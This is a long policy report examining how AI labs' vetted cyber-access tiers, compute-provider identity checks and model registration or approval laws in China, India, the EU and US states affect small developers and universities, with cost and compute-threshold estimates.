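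The companies also gain commercially. As Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out, selective access lets them sell models that they consider too risky to sell to everyone. The safety reason can still be true, but without vetting they would often earn nothing from these capabilities, which is a reason to expect the programmes to grow.

### Two ways of choosing defenders

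OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them.

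Anthropic first limited Claude Mythos Preview to a short list of organisations. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Press reports of about 40 members probably left out the launch partners, since Anthropic later put the initial total at roughly 50.

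In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A software company with 5,000 users can't meet a test like that, however honest it is. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. On that estimate, the 200 or so members were at most one in a thousand of those who needed access.

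Outsiders also could not check who had been admitted, because Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for a place, and European finance officials pressed it to admit local firms, which they feared would fall behind American ones, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (2026). Lobbying puts organisations without staff to do it at a disadvantage.

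A test by the UK's AI Security Institute bears on whether the narrow list was necessary, because it suggests that the two companies faced a similar danger. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, and Mythos in three of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but they were clearly in the same class, and OpenAI was offering the standard GPT-5.5 to the general public with its safeguards on. Anthropic held that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. A week after the June expansion, it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards that pass some high-risk requests to a weaker model. Anthropic made these safeguards deliberately conservative and expected them to catch some legitimate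 security work.

People outside Glasswing also benefited from it. The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, and anyone who uses the repaired software is safer without applying for anything. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Small developers still did not gain the ability to test their own software this way.

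Later steps have favoured a mix of large and small organisations. Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code, began using Mythos 5 in August, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that the tool was in public beta for customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. At the same time, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

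OpenAI had folded its programme into Daybreak, which had two tiers by August (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. That is at least ten times as many organisations as Glasswing had in June. However, the count of defenders does not separate lone researchers from employees, so it does not show whether the thousands of individuals promised access in April received it.

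OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. This is by far the largest attempt by either company to help people who could not otherwise afford access. The programme starts in the United States, and it is unclear whether it would help independent researchers who don't maintain a widely used project.

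### Who can join now

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of access for vetted security professionals with three levels and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. Its system is now much like OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
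| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether vulnerabilities are real |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and exploit development |
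| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests on critical systems such as power grids; Anthropic reviews applicants with the US government |

Individuals can now apply to both Anthropic and OpenAI, but only for the lowest tier of access. Anthropic includes its newest Mythos model in every tier and varies the safeguards. OpenAI holds its newest models back from the lowest tier, so a person with Daybreak Blue gets the same refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra as someone with no approval.

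According to OpenAI, Blue users whose workspace belongs to an organisation with Red approval get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, a slightly older model, than independent Blue users do. Two researchers could therefore pass the same identity check and do the same work, but the one whose employer has Red approval would have the more useful model.

An individual applying to Daybreak must also be 18 or over, pay for an eligible plan and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count, and Daybreak is not available in every region. The account protection that OpenAI requires from individuals isn't available on enterprise-managed accounts, so a researcher whose university runs their ChatGPT account would need the university to apply or have to pay for a separate personal account.

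The requirements of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* rise steeply after the first tier. Anthropic asks individuals seeking Defense Access for a document, perhaps a selfie, and a description of their security work, and aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access takes two weeks or longer and requires background checks, company-controlled devices and restrictions on outgoing network traffic. A testing firm must also have one of several credentials in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability.

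A smaller firm with none of these can still qualify if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and a recent report, contract or client reference. This route excludes firms less than a year old and one-person firms. Their best chance is the vulnerability credit, which a talented tester might earn in the first month.

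Anthropic invites universities to apply as organisations, but its lists of required evidence for Red Team applications cover companies' in-house testing teams, commercial testing firms and government teams. An academic group that studies attacks would have to present itself as an in-house team, prove that the university has a security programme and confirm that someone had authorised each test. Whoever administers the university's account would have to submit the application. A doctoral student could apply alone for Defense Access, but that doesn't cover exploit development.

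Freelancers face a different obstacle. Approval covers independent bug-hunting and security work on one's own systems, but work for clients needs a further application, which only an administrator of an approved organisation can submit.

Anthropic can refuse organisations for reasons beyond identity and paperwork. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to share access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI counts defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users, so one company may accept a firm that the other considers risky.

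### What applicants report

The few published accounts by individual applicants are mostly positive. One applicant, who writes a newsletter for the application-security site AppSec Santa (2026), ran into one of Claude's cybersecurity blocks in the morning, applied to Anthropic's programme and was approved the same afternoon. This is good evidence that an independent researcher could get in quickly during the programme's first weeks, when it still had one level of access.

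George Liu, who was already enrolled in OpenAI's programme, applied to Anthropic's on the day it released Mythos 5.1. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* sets out the steps for others to follow.

Both write publicly about technology under their own names, which gives a reviewer something to look up. Anthropic asks for links that it can check independently, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A capable researcher who has published nothing, perhaps because the work was confidential, might have more trouble getting verified. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days with stronger evidence. OpenAI's forum users had less recourse when their sessions expired.

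### What an unverified user can still do

Most ordinary programming needs no cybersecurity vetting. Anthropic lets all users do code review, threat modelling and patching, sort security alerts, and find vulnerabilities in their own source code. It may block malware analysis and testing whether an exploit works. OpenAI's standard tier also covers secure code review and patching, and includes the newest general models with standard safeguards.

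A small developer without approval can therefore ask a strong model to look for security holes in an app and repair them, but may not be able to ask for an attack that proves a hole was real or that the repair closed it. Bug hunters lose more, because companies often want such proof before they pay.

People who fail an ordinary identity check can lose access to more than those turned away from the cybersecurity programmes, because the identity check covers whole products. A developer who fails OpenAI's check keeps the models they already had, but how long those remain good enough depends on how fast the restricted models improve.

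## Would identity checks on computing power reach small labs and universities?

A developer who can't pass OpenAI's or Anthropic's check can rent chips instead and use them to run, adapt or even train an open-weight model, but only if the companies renting out the chips don't ask for the same documents. The scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 would require checks on hardly any small developers, while the rule that the US Commerce Department proposed a few months later would require them on nearly every foreign developer. The main reason for the difference is that Egan and Heim exempt anyone using less than a set amount of computation, and the Department's identity checks have no such threshold.

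### A line at the scale of GPT-4

A provider can calculate the most operations (single additions or multiplications) a customer could have carried out by multiplying the chip-hours on the customer's bill by the speed of the chip. Egan and Heim propose that providers keep a running total, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

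They expected few customers to come close to the threshold for checks. They argued that most projects use either very little compute or an enormous amount, because frontier developers spend so much more than everyone else. A customer who wants tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips also has to negotiate with a sales team, which may already check whether the customer can pay. The providers that can supply that many chips, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, can afford to run the checks.

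Besides having customers above the threshold fill out a form, providers would check them for signs of high risk to report to the government, such as an unclear source of funding, large flows of data to a country of concern, or a director who is also affiliated with a research institute there. An international university consortium could show some of these signs without doing anything wrong.

Egan and Heim also saw a chance to combine their scheme with the cloud rule that the Commerce Department was then preparing. Every cloud customer would get a light identity check, and the largest would get a full investigation. Small developers would still have their identities checked, but they would not be investigated.

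### Where real projects fall

Published figures for existing models show who would be above such a line. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the model. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives a fair estimate of the total.

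The table does this for four models. For xAI's Grok 4 it uses an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. The lines are 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which lawmakers and regulators have used for AI models. (10^23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros.)

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | Research group at the Singapore University of Technology and Design | 1.1 billion | 3 trillion | 2 × 10^22 | None |
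| MPT-7B | MosaicML, then a start-up | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 4 × 10^22 | None |
| Apertus | Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10^25 | 10^23, 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Not published | Not published | About 5 × 10^26 | All three |

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A threshold at that level would be 1,000 times the Singapore group's total and 500 times the start-up's, so Egan and Heim were right that it would exempt projects like these.

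MPT-7B would be much closer to a threshold of 10^23. Its final training run was below that by a factor of 2.5, but Egan and Heim note that development can use two to four times as much compute as the final run, because developers make repeated attempts. A provider that added up chip-hours would count the total for development, between 8 × 10^22 and 1.6 × 10^23, and might have to check the start-up.

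Universities have a further problem, because the provider's customer is whoever holds the account. If several research groups share a university's account, their use would be counted together, and five projects the size of TinyLlama would bring the total to 10^23. It would take 1,000 such projects to reach the GPT-4 line.

Academic researchers have already used more than 10^23 operations to train a model on rented chips. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, worked with university partners to train Evo 2, a model of DNA, on cloud servers. The calculation above puts its training at about 2 × 10^24 operations. The executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models of biological sequences and 10^26 for other models. The lower threshold reflected fears about biological weapons, and it is the one a university is most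 likely to cross.

### How falling costs move people over the line

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform almost 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, each chip does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, 10^25 cost about $14 million and 10^26 cost about $140 million.

MosaicML said in 2023 that it had spent about $200,000 on the final run of MPT-7B. At the prices above, the same money buys 1.4 × 10^23 operations, 3.5 times as many. A start-up with that budget would now cross a threshold of 10^23 operations, which MPT-7B did not reach. If the price of an operation keeps halving every two and a half years, a run of 10^25 operations would cost $7 million in 2029 and $3.5 million by the end of 2031, which is too much for most university groups but not for a start-up with investors.

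Richer developers have increased their training compute faster because their budgets have also grown. In 2023, a threshold at the scale of GPT-4 would have covered a handful of models. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations.

Regulators could raise the threshold as costs fall, and Egan and Heim wanted them to review it regularly. But developers also keep getting more capability from each operation, and Egan and Heim accepted that this might require a lower threshold. The right direction depends on the purpose of the check. The threshold should rise as the frontier moves if regulators want to watch only the few most capable models. To know about every model that can do what GPT-4 could do, they would have to keep lowering it, and it would eventually reach the amounts of computing power that start-ups and universities use.

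### A rule without a line

The Commerce Department's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), would require identity checks regardless of how much compute a customer uses. The amount matters only for a separate requirement that providers report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Department left the exact technical conditions for later.

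In some ways the identity check would be less strict than OpenAI's. The Department decided against collecting national identification numbers because it thought this would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Providers could verify people without documents, and would need a procedure for anyone who couldn't produce the documents they requested. A freelancer in Accra with no passport might pass using other evidence, if the provider chose to accept it.

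Providers would also have to tell the Department each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer and how many accounts they had refused to open. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes such figures. The government would at least know how many people were turned away under the rule, but not how many of them were honest.

Many customers buy cloud services through a reseller, which may offer local support or accept a local means of payment. The rule would treat American resellers as providers, but let them adopt the cloud company's procedures by agreement. Foreign resellers would need an identification programme that met American standards. If an American provider had evidence that a reseller had failed to maintain one, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. A large cloud company might decide that a small reseller in Senegal wasn't worth the paperwork, and the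 reseller's customers would then lose their supplier without ever undergoing an identity check.

The proposal may have a gap. The Department said that a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company would not count as an American provider. A customer who signed a contract with the subsidiary might therefore avoid the check, unless the subsidiary counted as a foreign reseller.

### What it would cost a small provider

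The Department estimated that its proposal would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide because the Department did not know how many companies it would regulate. The low figure is based on about 25 providers. The high one also includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, although the Department thought most of them would not be affected. Of those 1,812 resellers, 99 per cent had 500 employees or fewer. Divided equally, the high estimate comes to about $93,000 a year for each company.

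The Department had allowed two weeks of a manager's time to develop an identity-check programme. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, cloud providers and data centres, told the Department that one of its members thought starting a programme could take smaller companies a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million.

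The $1 million covers only start-up costs, whereas the Department's $93,000 includes running costs. Spread over ten years at 7 per cent interest, as the Department spread its own start-up costs, $1 million comes to about $142,000 a year. According to the coalition, the Department assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year. The start-up cost alone would then be between $142 and $1,420 for each new account.

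This is one unnamed company's estimate, submitted by a coalition that wanted the Department to withdraw the rule. A small provider could probably spend much less by sending applicants to a vendor, as OpenAI does. But the coalition had already pointed out that a provider would still have to rebuild its sign-up process around the vendor, store sensitive records securely and track who owned each corporate customer.

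Its comparison with banks is weaker. A 2022 survey found that banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review, while the Department estimated $39 and 20 minutes per check. But banks look into where money comes from, often for companies with complicated ownership, so checking a student who wants to rent one chip should be far cheaper.

Even at $142 a customer, a small provider would lose money on many foreign students and hobbyists. Because the rule covers free trials, the provider might first stop offering them abroad. It might then refuse all foreign customers, which would remove most of its legal risk, although it would still need a way to tell who was foreign. Large providers would have less reason to do either, because they could spread the cost over many more accounts.

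The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also expected over-compliance, because the proposal carries civil and criminal penalties but does not list steps that would guarantee compliance. The coalition argued that providers that could afford it would adopt the strictest reading, and smaller ones would face permanent legal uncertainty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which mostly speaks for business as a whole, likewise called know-your-customer requirements "costly, burdensome (especially to small businesses)".

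The Department considered exempting small providers but decided against it because attackers could use the exempt ones. This is a serious objection, since a criminal who wants to rent a server without proving their identity will look for a provider that doesn't check, and exempting every small provider would leave many to choose from.

Under the proposal, a provider could also avoid the identity checks by showing that it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) suggested that providers might do this together, as a consortium. It added that the Department would have to specify what such a programme must contain, give providers time to build it and allow them due process before withdrawing the exemption. A ten-person hosting company could hardly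 meet those standards alone but might do so as a member of a consortium. Its customers would then not face identity checks, though they could still be cut off if the provider's software mistook their work for an attack.

### What has become law

There has been no public sign that the Department has finished or withdrawn its proposal since March 2025, the date of the copy summarised in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order in January 2025, removing the legal basis for the proposed duties to report training runs and police foreign resellers. The proposed identity checks rest on a different order, which Trump signed in January 2021.

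The Remote Access Security Act would create a different power. The Bureau of Industry and Security could require licences for remote use of controlled chips, as it already does for exporting them, and punish violations. The bill passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

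The Act would let the bureau write rules, so its effect on small developers would depend on those rules, though some identity check would be hard to avoid. The number of providers that would have to run one depends partly on how the Act defines cloud infrastructure. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate's version defines it too narrowly.

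In November 2026 the bureau acted without waiting for the Act, through its licence rule on chips for data centres with Chinese customers. The rule's threshold of about 760 H100s measures how much computing a data centre provides at once, whereas Egan and Heim's measures a customer's total use. At 40 per cent of full speed, 760 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the threshold is well below what a frontier developer uses but far above what a university group normally rents. A data centre might still drop small customers to avoid asking who owns them.

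Licences to export the chips themselves could also introduce identity checks. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips going to China and Macau and began deciding case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The bureau can attach conditions to a licence, which could include rules about who may use the chips.

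### When the university has to do the checking

Many academics never rent computing power from a commercial provider because their university or a national centre runs a shared cluster. If the law treated the cluster as a compute provider, the university or centre would have to check its users' identities.

The wording of the 2024 proposal might extend identity checks to small labs and universities. It covers any American person or organisation that lets users run software of their choice on its computing resources, even for free. An American university that gives free accounts to collaborators in Kenya seems to fit that description. The Department's cost estimate covers cloud companies and telecommunications resellers but not universities, so the Department probably didn't have universities in mind. A university lawyer would still have to decide whether to rely on that omission.

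Universities already know who their own students and employees are, but visiting researchers, partners abroad and short-term project members are harder to verify. The administrators of a small cluster may have no compliance staff, and if a mistake could bring a penalty, their easiest option would be to close outside accounts. Researchers at poorer universities, who rely on partners for compute, would lose the most.

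Egan and Heim also raised the possibility of covering organisations that use their own chips, if those chips could exceed the threshold. Few academic clusters are that large. A campus machine with 100 H100s would need about 16 years to perform the 2 × 10^25 operations attributed to GPT-4. Isambard-AI, the national supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 chips of similar speed and could do it in about three and a half months if it ran nothing else. A cluster like that has professional staff and a formal application process, so adding an identity check would be fairly easy. If the threshold were 10^23 operations, the campus machine would also be covered, because it could reach that in about a month.

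## Do model registration and approval rules keep small developers out?

A developer with enough computing power to train or adapt a model may still have to deal with an authority before other people can use it. How hard that is for a small developer depends mostly on what triggers the rule. In China, the trigger is offering an AI service to the public. In the EU, California and New York, it is the amount of computation, sometimes combined with the developer's revenue. The US federal government reviews models whose hacking ability passes a secret threshold.

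### China: almost every public service has to file

China has the longest-running compulsory system. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers almost any chatbot open to the public. The measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a doctoral student can train a model without filing anything.

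A provider applies to the regulator's provincial office with a self-assessment, its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A technical standard from February 2024 requires at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions. People must check at least 4,000 samples of the training data, of which 98 per cent must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of the harmless ones. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the application to the national regulator.

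China's "filing" system works as approval rather than registration for public services, because a provider can't lawfully open one until the regulator accepts its application. The government therefore does have the veto that the James Madison Institute attributed to it, but the veto doesn't cover research or a company's internal tools.

The paperwork alone would not keep out most small companies. If checking one sample takes a minute, one person could check 4,000 samples in about 67 hours, or less than two weeks of work. The wait and the uncertainty are probably bigger obstacles. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, that it had asked other companies what to change, and that the process took months. A start-up with few contacts and six months of savings might not last that long.

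In August 2023 the regulator gave its first approvals to eight organisations, including Baidu, ByteDance, well-funded start-ups such as Zhipu and MiniMax, and two state-backed research institutes. By the end of 2024 it had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year. It publishes the names of services that pass, but not how many applicants fail or give up.

Another 105 apps had used a lighter procedure by then. An app that only calls a model whose maker has already filed can register with the provincial office instead. This is the obvious choice for a three-person company, because the model's maker has already done the expensive part, but it limits what the company can build. A company that adapts an open-weight model and offers the result to the public generally has to make the full filing. The 2024 standard also requires anyone who builds on another developer's model to choose one that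 the authorities have on file, which rules out most foreign models.

### India: two weeks of asking permission

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were still under test or unreliable. It gave them 15 days to report how they had complied. The advisory followed a dispute over what Google's Gemini had told a user about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Every language model is unreliable to some degree, so the wording could have covered all of them, and the ministry had not set up a procedure for applying for permission.

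The objectors included Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, who called the rule a bad move by India, and Pratik Desai, who was building AI tools for Indian farmers and said the news had left him demotivated. On 4 March the minister of state, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the rule was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, but the advisory contained no such exemption. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and kept a duty to label unreliable models.

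The original advisory was probably not legally binding. But for two weeks, a small developer in India had to decide whether to rely on the text of a government notice or a minister's social media post, while a large company could ask its lawyers or the ministry.

### Laws that exempt small developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. That much computation costs about $140 million to rent. These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

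New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and it exempted universities' academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. A small developer can tell from its own accounts that neither state's main duties apply to it.

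The EU's AI Act reaches much smaller projects. Its duties on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Guidelines from the European Commission treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must

- keep technical documentation for the authorities,
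- give information to companies that build on the model,
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, and
- publish a summary of the training data.

The Act exempts providers of free, open-source models from the documentation requirements and from informing other companies. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The open-source exemption doesn't apply to such models, and their providers must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require approval for general-purpose models above or below this threshold.

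Apertus, the Swiss universities' open model, falls between the EU AI Act's two training-compute thresholds. Its developers would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and they said they designed the model with the Act's transparency duties in mind. TinyLlama and MPT-7B would fall below both thresholds. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but a university that publishes a model for anyone to use probably can't rely on that exemption.

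The relief for small firms is also uneven. For most breaches, the Act as adopted in 2024 sets a small firm's maximum fine at a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is lower. Providers of general-purpose models don't get this concession and can be fined up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, although the Commission must keep the fine proportionate.

### How modifying a model can bring duties

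Many small developers start from an open-weight model and continue its training on their own data, for example to teach it a language that its makers neglected. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become providers of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Their duties then cover only the modification, so they would document their own training data but not the original model's.

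A small developer could not afford to reach this limit with a large model. A third of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost roughly $18 million at $2 per chip-hour. For a model trained with 10^23 operations, which only just counts as general-purpose, a third would cost about $47,000. A start-up or a university group could easily spend that, so the rule is more likely to apply to someone who heavily adapts a small model than to someone who lightly adapts a huge one.

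Developers often don't know how much computation the original model took to train, because its maker never published the figure. Under the guidelines, they should then use a threshold of a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original is a systemic-risk model. A careful developer would need to find out which threshold applies, and may have to pay for advice even if it turns out to have no obligations.

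California avoids most of this problem by counting only the computation the developer itself used. Someone who adapts another company's frontier model would have to use 10^26 operations of their own before the law applied.

### What compliance might cost

The best-known cost estimates for the EU concern a separate part of the Act, its rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that ranks job applicants. Those rules apply regardless of how much computation a system uses, so a two-person company may have to meet all the requirements, though the Act offers small firms simpler paperwork and lower fees.

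In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its proposed rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that had criticised the proposal, put the cost at up to €400,000 for a company with a turnover of €10 million.

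Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the €400,000 figure assumed a company had to build a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product) from nothing. Many established firms already have one, which makes the figure too high for industry as a whole. New software companies usually don't, so the assumption is fairly realistic for them. A tiny firm's procedures would presumably be simpler and cheaper than those of a firm with €10 million in sales, but it would also have far less revenue to pay for them.

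These estimates were made before EU lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models, so they can't be used to calculate what compliance would cost for Apertus or a modified model. A copyright policy and a data summary should cost much less than a quality management system, though a developer who kept poor records could take a long time to write the summary.

### The United States: a voluntary review with secret rules

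President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 places no duty on small developers, or formally on anyone. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. EDUCAUSE, the higher-education technology association, concluded that the order adds no regulatory obligations for universities (*President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*).

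The order tells agencies to test models' cyber capabilities using a classified process. The National Security Agency's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The threshold is also classified, and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Under California's law, a small lab can add up its own computation and know that it is exempt. It can't do the same under the order, because the test of hacking skill is secret and a small model trained specifically to find software flaws might score well. The order lets the lab ask the government for a ruling but sets no deadline for an answer.

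At the end of July, the administration finished the framework that was supposed to fill in these details, but its contents are known only from leaks. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a source told Fortune that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). If the reports are right, very few small labs would be covered, because very few have a state-of-the-art model.

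Accounts differ on whether small companies had any say. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists "a variety of smaller companies" at the White House briefing on 4 August, along with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Uninvited companies did not know what it contained, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

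Many small labs release open-weight models, which the framework apparently leaves out. Some people in the industry told Nolan that this helps companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that the government had reviewed. Both effects are plausible, and there is no evidence yet on which is larger. The exemption may not last. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported in August that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

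A voluntary review can still be hard to refuse. The Brennan Center points out that developers know they could face legal and financial backlash if they release a model without government approval, and the June export order against Anthropic is a recent example. That same month, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

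OpenAI could handle this by talking to officials. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met with the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A ten-person lab with a surprisingly capable model would first have to find out which officials to contact.

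### Who was allowed to use GPT-5.6

The review has also kept out users, most of whom will never build a frontier model. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with about 20 companies. Axios reported a day earlier, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

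It is not quite clear who chose the 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company had "shared" their participation with the government, which sounds like notification. Axios reported that the government approved the partners, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer.

Later evidence favours Axios's account. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued in September to obtain the framework and related records. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) sets out its case, including the complaint that officials were choosing which customers get access without any oversight. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to list them. The list describes 28 as messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model, according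 to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

The administration approved OpenAI's broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress, and the model became public the next day. Everyone except the 20 or so companies and any that OpenAI added in the meantime had waited only 13 days. But the 28 messages run from 25 June to 17 September, about one every three days, so officials kept clearing partners for ten weeks after GPT-5.6 became public. The list doesn't include which models the messages concerned or how long other customers waited for them.

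### Are there any criteria for early access?

The government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order tells developers and officials to select them together, to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines "trusted partner" and sets no limit on how long early access may last. The 30 days of government testing come before release to trusted partners, and the order sets no deadline for public release, so in principle a model could stay with the chosen partners indefinitely.

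Another part of the order tells the government's cybersecurity agency to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Some small organisations could therefore benefit. The list doesn't include small AI labs or universities, but it gives only examples.

The government says it withheld the 28 messages because the partners come from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's cyber director. If so, to be considered, a developer must be a customer that an AI company thinks worth putting forward. A researcher who pays $20 a month is unlikely to be one, and neither the order nor the reports about the framework mention a way to apply directly.

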